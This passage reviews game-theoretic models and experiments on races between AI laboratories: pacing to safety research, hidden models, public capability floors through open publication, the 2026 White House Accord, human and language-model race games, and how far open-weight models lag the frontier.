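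Pacing also has to begin in time. Suppose the firms are level but already above the threshold, and the hazard is 3 percent. They pause if safety research needs less than about 6.4 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they race, because pausing would mean giving up growth for years while the danger continued.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If it moves at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the limits in the table fall from 2 and 5 percent to 1 and 2.5 percent, because racing adds less growth. A hazard of 3 percent is then enough for a leader to slow down on its own. If the hazard rises with distance, a patient firm also has more reason to pace, because it gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race.

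However, cooperation between firms isn't always safe. Fudenberg and Koh find another equilibrium in which firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. It exists when the hazard and discount rate together are less than the growth a firm gets from its own progress, as they are in the example at 3 percent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to regulate. In the model's pacing profile, the leader slows down out of self-interest but loses its lead, because the follower races until the two are level. Amodei wants companies to coordinate so that they can slow down without sacrificing commercial advantage. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leader's position, so followers would have less reason to accept it than to accept the pacing profile.

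### Why hidden models undermine pacing

Firms can see what their rivals release, but not always what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, a fixed period before a new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival.

A firm that secretly speeds up can now build a lead before its rival notices. If the rival takes L years to notice, the firm is (1 − g)L units ahead by then. The rival may respond by racing, but it can't close the gap because it can go no faster than the firm. A longer lag makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

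Pacing is impossible at low hazards even without a lag, and it can survive any lag at hazards above the upper limit. In between, it survives only up to a critical lag. In the example, the paper's formula gives a critical lag of nearly 12 years if the hazard is 3 percent, but only 13 months if it is 2.1 percent. Secrecy thus matters most when pacing is barely better than racing. The critical lags also shrink as everything speeds up, to about 14 months and six weeks if all the rates in the example, including the discount rate, are ten times as high.

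When the lag exceeds the critical value, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma again. Both prefer pacing together to racing each other, but each would race if it expected the other to pace. They can therefore gain by agreeing to reveal their progress before they release anything.

The first step in Amodei's plan would do this by placing evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, inside each company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and proposed requiring them by law. Fudenberg and Koh also use METR as an example, and their result supports the proposal as long as rivals learn what the evaluators see.

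The formal model assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its developer releases it. This looks doubtful, because developers already use unreleased systems to build better ones. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier system this way, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). If internal use is dangerous, a secret race can end in disaster before the other firm knows the race has begun.

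### Pacing with a public floor

A fixed floor that takes the same percentage of profit at every level of capability leaves all three regions where they were, since the firms' profits in this model are exponential. A trailing floor makes pacing more attractive, because it ties profit to the speed at which the firms are advancing. (These calculations are again not Fudenberg and Koh's.)

Suppose two firms sell to different customers. Each earns $200 million a year plus $100 million for every unit of its lead over the public floor, which follows a year behind. If the firms race at full speed, the lead is one unit and each earns $300 million. If they pace themselves to safety research, at half speed, the lead is half a unit and each earns $250 million. With a discount rate of 5 percent and an annual hazard λ from racing, steady pacing is worth 250/0.05 and steady racing 300/(0.05 + λ), in millions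 of dollars, so the firms prefer pacing if the hazard is above 1 percent a year. This threshold falls to about 0.6 percent if the floor is six months behind and rises to 1.7 percent if it is two years behind.

A short lag would also help against secret racing. If the floor follows released models by six months, a rival can get within half a unit of the leader, however long the leader has prepared in secret. When safety research moves at half speed, this limit takes effect if models stay hidden for more than a year. If rivals could copy each released model immediately, a secret racer would gain no lead, and pacing would hold at any deployment lag as long as both firms preferred it to racing.

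But a leader might respond by keeping its AI models secret for longer, much as some leaders shelve innovations in Aghion, Harris and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh's model rules out this response because it fixes the deployment lag and allows no profit from an unreleased AI model.

The model also assigns all the danger to the most advanced system, so a free copy that is six months old adds nothing to the hazard. This assumption is reasonable for a disaster that begins with a new capability, but much less reasonable for misuse, which may become more likely as more people obtain the same capability. If the floor itself is above the safety threshold, the leaders can pause and the public will still be exposed until safety research catches up with the models already in circulation.

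## Publishing every finding at once: Gan's model of three laboratories

Most of the public floors so far were added to models that had none. Gan's own model includes one, in the version where laboratories publish every capability finding at once. He finds that this publication slows the laboratories to the pace they would choose if a single rule bound them all.

### The value of a month

The model builds on the simpler, single-laboratory model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over that period.

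A laboratory divides its computing power K between customers, safety research and capability research. If x is the share that goes to capability research, capability rises at the rate

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\sqrt{xK}.$$

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research, which grows tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. K doubles every six months. Because of the square root, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace. At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and the period lasts 18 months. A laboratory that halves its capability research finishes only about four months later, because it has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.

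Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard rate is

$$\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S},$$

where h is the danger of having a model in use and k the danger of each step to a stronger one. In the main calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

Delay therefore gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each existing model for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. At full speed, the extra knowledge from a month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so V is about 0.083 after rounding. The month of delay thus lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to about 1.30, and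 the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

Everything that follows depends on safety research being productive. If laboratories learned nothing from it, delay would only add exposure, and in the calibration they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### When a racing laboratory will wait

Suppose N laboratories each develop their own AI, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have. Without a catastrophe, each keeps a base profit B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival for the prize by e<sup>κ</sup>. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

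If three equally advanced laboratories each have a base profit of $100 million and compete for a $300 million prize, each can expect $200 million if there is no catastrophe. (The ratio of prize to base profit is Gan's, but the dollar amounts are illustrative.) If one laboratory does enough extra research to finish a month early, its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 percent, which is worth $5 million, or 2.5 percent of its expected $200 million. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate r.

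Hurrying lowers the laboratory's chance of surviving to collect. But its research accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month early adds only V/3 to the risk. The laboratory keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches 2.75 percent, at which point V is about 8.3 percent.

In general, let π be the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own:

$$\pi=\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}.$$

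A month's head start then adds κ(N − 1)π/N to the proportional value of a laboratory's position. Setting the cost of hurrying equal to the gain gives

$$\frac{V}{N}=r+\frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which a racing laboratory will accept another month of delay. The term Nr is the discount rate multiplied by the number of laboratories, because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard. The other term is the incentive to race, which grows with the reward for a head start (κ), the number of rivals (N − 1) and the prize's share of the total (π).

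If one rule sets the same research share for everyone, the laboratories all finish together. Hurrying no longer changes anyone's odds, and the industry as a whole bears the whole hazard, so the condition becomes

$$V=r.$$

With three laboratories and a π of one half, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the coordinated hurdle of 0.25 percent. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard that each laboratory ignores adds 0.5, and the contest adds 7.5.

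### From 18 months to 69

| Three laboratories | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

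Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent, because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than all the computing power the laboratory started with.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project for regulating American AI companies, where they appear only "for the sake of example". He then assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ so that this was their best choice. The model calculates how far the laboratories would slow down if they no longer had reasons to race.

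Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If the laboratories first count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of the ignored hazard multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds needs three times as large a reduction in hazard before it will wait, whatever its reason for hurrying. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the improvement.

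The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second and 44 percent on average. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard they ignore are enough to make laboratories spend more than half their computing power on research, even without a contest.

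At such low risks, a common rule would also do much less. Gan doesn't report a case with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but his formulas imply that in that case racing laboratories would put everything they could into research and finish in about 15 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend the research only to about 22 months and lower the chance to about 4 percent. The laboratories count only their own losses, so the public might still want them to go much more slowly.

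In the main calibration, adding laboratories makes the race faster and more dangerous. Two laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into research and finish in 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures assume that a new laboratory takes a share of a fixed total hazard. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as laboratories join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

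### Why full publication ends the race

Now suppose the laboratories publish every capability finding at once. They all work from the same knowledge, so research by any one advances them all. None can get ahead, so each wins the prize with probability 1/N however hard it works, and the contest term disappears.

The ignored hazard disappears as well. In an ordinary race, a laboratory can bring its own finish forward by a month while adding to the danger from only one of three projects. Under full publication, it can't finish a month early without bringing the other two forward by a month as well, which adds three times as much hazard. If z is the average research share, the laboratories stop speeding up when

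$$V(z)=r.$$

This condition is the same as under the common rule, so the takeoff period again lasts 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If there were no contest but the laboratories still kept their work separate, the chance would be 12 percent.

In Gan's model, the shared frontier advances with the average of the laboratories' research shares rather than their sum. Sharing findings therefore doesn't speed up research by sparing laboratories from repeating each other's work. Using the sum would give the same result, because each laboratory would do less research until the shared frontier moved at the pace they all preferred.

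The condition contains neither the prize nor the base profit. A floor with no lag would slow the race even if the prize stayed as large as before, because no laboratory could improve its chance of winning.

The AI Futures Project had made a similar argument without a formal model. It proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 percent, on safety research and publish the code and results. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, but it might not need to if the work is published. A company that used this computing power to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

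### Lags, secrets and foreign rivals

Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. One is that they are delayed, which gives the publisher a head start and restores part of the contest. With κ at 0.075, a laboratory that finishes six months before two rivals has a 44 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

A lag can also tempt a laboratory to stop research and copy. Suppose, in the dollar example, that one laboratory does this and gets the finished technology free six months after its two rivals complete it, while they continue at full speed. Its chance of the prize falls from 33 to 24 percent, but its own third of the hazard almost disappears, so the chance that everyone avoids catastrophe rises from 25 to 39 percent. Its expected payoff rises from about $48 million to about $64 million. Gan doesn't make this calculation,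 and it doesn't show where the race would end up, because if all three laboratories waited there would be nothing to copy. But it suggests that a trailing floor could reduce the number of laboratories racing.

Secrecy is another problem, because Gan's result covers only research that goes into the shared pool. A laboratory that also works in private can use everyone else's findings and withhold its own. Gan doesn't claim that laboratories will stay open without enforcement, and even an open-weight developer can keep its methods private. The AI Futures Project would have auditors with access to company records check that companies publish their capability findings. It would also let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built, because they might otherwise avoid safety research on their best systems.

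Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read what domestic laboratories publish, and this may be its most serious omission. The slow pace would take 51 months longer than the race, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if American development halted. It puts China's current lag at four to eight months and thinks much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. If Chinese laboratories could read every American finding and keep their own work private, they would be well placed to take the lead, and American laboratories would then be racing again.

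If foreign competition allows a delay of only a year, the last row of the table applies, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent rather than 6 percent. For similar reasons, the AI Futures Project would publish all AI research under an international agreement, but only safety research if the United States acts alone. It adds that the case against publishing is weaker if Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

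### Which profits a floor takes away

If a floor falls short of full publication, the laboratories still compete, but what they compete for may change. Gan doesn't study partial floors, but we can work out their effect from the formula for the racing hurdle, because the prize and the base profit enter it only through π.

In the main calibration, the prize is three times each laboratory's base profit and π is one half. Halving the prize lowers π to 1.5/(1.5 + 3), or one third. Halving the base profit instead raises π to 3/(3 + 1.5), or two thirds. The remaining columns follow from Gan's formulas and calibration.

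| Effect of the floor | Prize's share (π) | Racing hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Halves the prize | 1/3 | 5.8% | 15% | 25 months | 59% |
| Halves base profit | 2/3 | 10.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Halves both | 1/2 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Removes the prize | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

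The dollar example shows why losing base profit speeds up the race. A laboratory initially expects $200 million, and a month's head start is worth $5 million, or 2.5 percent of what it has at stake. If a floor halves its base profit to $50 million, the laboratory expects $150 million, but the head start is still worth $5 million, now 3.3 percent. The added risk of losing everything is unchanged, so the laboratory has more reason to hurry. If the floor instead halves the prize, the laboratory also expects $150 million, but the head start is worth only $2.5 million, or 1.7 percent.

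So two floors that cost a laboratory the same amount can have opposite effects on its speed. The race slows only if the prize falls by a larger proportion than the base profit. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule gave a similar result, in which a fixed floor left a leader with less to lose.

A free model at today's level seems more likely to reduce base profit, B, than the prize. It competes with the ordinary services that a laboratory would still sell if it missed the prize, but it can't do what the final system will do. A trailing floor also threatens the prize if it would soon make the final system free. How much a floor reduces each is an empirical question that can't be settled within Gan's model. Because B is what a laboratory would own at the end of the takeoff period, a fall in this year's sales matters only if it lowers B.

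The sizes of these effects depend on Gan's assumption that the prize makes up half of the total value. The assumed racing speed determines only the product of κ and π, so a smaller prize with a more decisive contest would produce the same speed. If π were one quarter and κ twice as large, halving the prize would lower the hurdle to 5.0 percent and halving base profit would raise it to 12.8 percent. If π were three quarters and κ correspondingly smaller, the figures would be 6.8 and 9.3 percent. The directions stay the same, but a floor changes the hurdle less when the prize is a larger share of the total value.

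A floor could also make the contest less decisive, for instance by letting customers switch more easily to whichever system they prefer. In Gan's calculations, halving κ lowers research's share of computing power to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent.

New entrants could undo these gains. Suppose a floor halves the prize but also lowers the cost of entry enough that two more laboratories join, each with the same base profit as the others. Gan's formula then gives a hurdle of 8.2 percent, nearly the same as for three laboratories and the full prize.

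### The White House Accord

Gan applies his model to the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control: internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

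The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler complains that it lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

Gan's objection would apply even if the oversight were excellent. The accord doesn't limit the computing power used for capability research or change the reward for arriving first, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month. Audits could still make development safer by getting laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But because development would be safer, the laboratories would also race harder,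 putting all their remaining computing power into capability research and leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

If the audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, the laboratories would cancel out 26 to 34 percent of the improvement by going faster. These figures describe what more or better safety research could achieve, and Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work.

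A voluntary promise to slow down would also fail in the model, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. If only one kept the promise and cut its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals would slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three laboratories would achieve. Such a rule might conflict with competition law, because it would require rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products.

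The accord suggests that its four layers might one day become law. That would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, let alone their capability findings. In Gan's model, the race slows only if a common rule limits every laboratory's research or every laboratory publishes its findings at once, and the accord requires neither.

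## Race experiments with people and with language models

In Gan's model, laboratories weigh a month's head start against the added risk of losing everything. Real competitors may not calculate like that. In Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), people played for money in a small version of Han and colleagues' race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) had language models play the same game.

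### The game

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against an anonymous partner, with both acting as technology companies. In every round the two chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each choice also earned points:

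| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Tied players each faced the same risk. Losers faced no such risk and kept their points from the rounds.

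With a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each on average, and two who always choose Unsafe expect 27. A player who always chooses Unsafe against an always-Safe rival earns only 49, so neither of two Safe players has reason to switch to always choosing Unsafe. But either could gain by choosing Unsafe in just one round of nine, which beats a Safe rival by half a step and wins the whole prize at a risk of less than 7 percent.

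Before the race, participants revealed their attitude to risk by choosing one of six coin-flip gambles. The safest gave 28 points either way, and the riskiest gave 2 or 70.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's choice of gamble would predict who chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict who chose it.

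A treatment added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, produced 64 percent Unsafe choices. But South Africans made up 69 percent of that group and only 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference between the treatments is not statistically significant in the regressions, which control for nationality.

The two findings for which the experiment is named and cited came from exploring the data afterwards. One is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The effect is smaller in an analysis that accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play. For players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raises the odds by about a third in that analysis, but nearly doubles them in the main one. The adjustment may correct too much,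 since a pair's general level partly reflects the players' responses to each other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the relationship reversed, and each step ahead was associated with about 20 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe again.

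Part of this pattern arises because people who often choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to be in front. The experiment did not assign anyone to be ahead or behind, and Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the estimates as causal.

The rules also give players who are behind a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. A player too far behind to win can't suffer a setback, and Unsafe earns at least 1.4 points more per round than Safe. Unsafe choices by players who are behind may therefore show determination to catch up, or just that they are taking the extra points when they don't risk a setback.

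### A model with four habits

To explain the results, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model like those of Han and colleagues, with four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

If imitation depends strongly on success, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the copier that opens with Unsafe does best at 60 percent, and the copier that opens with Safe does best at 90 percent. The copier that opens with Safe benefits from losing the race. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Unsafe, it finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. The rival has 118.4 points but only a one in ten chance of keeping them, so its expected score is 11.8.

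*Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructed the model and reports that this version predicts Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three levels of risk. The predicted drop comes between 60 and 90 percent risk, where people's behaviour did not change.

The version that fits best is much noisier. Players copy someone who earned 50 points more than they did only about 62 percent of the time, and they sometimes pick a habit at random. This version reproduces the modest fall in Unsafe play between the 10 and 60 percent treatments and the similar levels at 60 and 90 percent. But a good fit isn't strong evidence when the model has two adjustable parameters and only three treatments to match. None of the four habits takes account of who is ahead, so the model supports the finding about answering a rival in kind but not the one about falling behind.

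### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models, each playing against itself: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models. People were in the middle, at 56 percent.

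The table gives the rates by maximum risk for people and for the five models with published figures, each based on 20 players per level. The last column shows the share of weight on the rival's last move in a statistical model that predicts each group's next choice from five facts about the race.

| | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% risk | Unsafe at 90% risk | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
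| People | 64% | 56% | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% | 7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 34% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, which makes it look like a good substitute for them, but its rival's moves had little effect on its choices. The rival's last move carried 51 percent of the weight in Claude Sonnet 5's choices, close to the human figure, yet Sonnet chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did. Claude Opus 5 responded almost entirely to the stated risk, choosing Unsafe nearly every time when the risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

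People also varied much more. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds of all the races into eleven typical patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two.

The version with more players used only the two OpenAI models, in 180 races of three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time in groups of three, four and five, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with group size. The payoffs also change as players join. When everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point per round in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five.

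In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 percent) than in the lead (63 percent). *Humans Are More Diverse* attributes this reversal to the same mechanical effect as in the human data, in which players who often choose Unsafe end up in the lead.

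Changing the sentence about the executive's taste for risk from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the language models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game, either. The study's comprehension test covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. The larger models may do much better, but the study didn't give them the test.

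Language models are poor substitutes for people in this game. If a public floor changed how one model played, we could not infer that it would change people's behaviour in the same way, or even another model's. Language models could still help researchers find confusing instructions before paying human participants.

### Would lifting the laggard calm the race?

If falling behind makes people reckless, a public floor that lifts them might make them more careful. That overlooks the leader, whose lead shrinks by the same amount. Suppose both players have just chosen Safe, and that level players choose Unsafe half the time. By Domingos and Han's estimate, a player two steps behind would then choose Unsafe about 64 percent of the time and the player two steps ahead about 36 percent. A floor that brought them level would move both to 50 percent. The laggard would be calmer, the leader more reckless,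 and the average the same. (This calculation is not theirs, and it treats their estimate as a causal effect.)

A public capability floor might not make laggards choose Unsafe less often. If they choose it because they have nothing to lose, the floor gives them a chance of winning the prize, and so something to protect. If they choose it because they hope to catch up, the floor makes the prize easier to win and may encourage them further. The experiment is consistent with both explanations.

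### Experiments that come close

No published race experiment appears to combine a choice about safety with a public baseline. Two experiments have varied something like a baseline, but the only choice in those races was how hard to work.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 participants in Montreal raced in pairs to reach 16 points of knowledge. In some races both players started at 0, and in others both started at 8, much as if a public floor had raised them equally. Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.34 when players started at 8 and 1.19 when they started at 0. But the difference appeared only in sessions that began with the races from 8, so participants may have just tried less hard as the session went on.

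Their results for players at different positions are more relevant to a floor that lifts only the follower. Effort averaged about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers, so bringing a follower level would probably make both work harder. This pattern may not be general, since Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were slightly behind.

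*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015) describes a contest that came closer to a trailing floor. Boudreau and Lakhani invited 733 members of the programming site TopCoder to write software for comparing gene sequences. In one group, everyone could see and reuse each solution as soon as someone submitted it, which amounts to a floor with no lag. In another, solutions stayed secret until the two-week contest ended.

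| | Solutions secret | Solutions published at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members who took part | 19% | 14% |
| Hours worked by each participant | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Best score | 71 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 11 |

Publication reduced effort, as it does in Gan's model, but the best solution was much better because people built on each other's work. Gan's model leaves out that gain. If AI developers resemble the programmers, publishing every finding could reduce the effort put into racing without slowing progress at the frontier. The contest is weak evidence for this because it had only one group of each kind. The prizes also differed, since half the money in the open group went to people whose solutions others had reused.

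### Two floor treatments

A direct test could keep Domingos and Han's game and add a floor under either players' positions or their payoffs. The designs and calculations here are not theirs. The table shows a player's expected points over a race of average length, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, if each player makes the same choice every round.

| | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
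|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| Laggard moves level after every round | 59 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 27.2 |
| Loser gets at least 30 | 59 | 48.6 | 30 | 27.2 |
| Everyone gets at least 30, even after a setback | 59 | 66.6 | 30 | 45.2 |

In the original game, players do better by matching their rival. If the computer moves the player who is behind up to the leader's position after every round, the players always share the prize, and Safe is better whatever the rival does. A player also no longer gains by choosing Unsafe just once.

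A guaranteed position some way behind the leader could have the opposite effect. Suppose both players know that they are in the last of nine rounds, and that the leader has chosen Unsafe four times and the follower never. The leader is two steps ahead and certain to win, so its best final choice is Safe. If a floor has kept the follower only half a step behind, the follower can draw level by choosing Unsafe while the leader chooses Safe. That would cut the leader's expected points from about 84 to 47. The leader does better by also choosing Unsafe, which keeps the whole prize and raises its expected points to 77. The experiment should therefore test floors at several distances behind the leader, including zero. It should also put some players behind at random, to separate the effect of being behind from the habits of people who fall behind.

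The effect of a guaranteed minimum payoff depends on whether it covers setbacks. If only the loser is guaranteed at least 30 points, always playing Safe is better than always playing Unsafe against either a Safe or an Unsafe rival, although a player still gains by playing Unsafe for a single round against a Safe rival. If the guarantee also covers a winner who suffers a setback, always playing Unsafe is better against both kinds of rival. The difference corresponds to whether a company that causes a disaster could start again with free technology.

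People may respond less than the table implies. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, found that participants took more risk when they didn't bear their full losses, but far less than theory predicted. The extra risk-taking grew as they repeated the game, so participants in a floor experiment should play several races. Detecting a difference as large as the one between the 10 and 60 percent treatments would take about 135 people per treatment if partners' choices were independent, but they aren't, so the experiment would need more.

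## Open-weight models as a public floor, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has run such an experiment, but the AI market already has a trailing floor. Developers keep publishing open-weight models, and the best of them can do roughly what the best closed models could do a few months earlier. (A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay for access.) It is hard to tell what effects the floor has had, because we can't observe the same market without it. But we can see how far the floor trails the best closed models, how much the leading laboratories still earn, and what they did while the floor rose.

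### How long the lag is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This lag averaged four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The test favors open models, because a closed model counts as ahead only if its lead exceeds the statistical uncertainty. If an open model must have the higher score to count as caught up, the lag is six months.

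Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a newer figure from a different index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. In practice, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so the constant lag in the formal examples is at best an average.

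Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking ability.

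| Tester | What it tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
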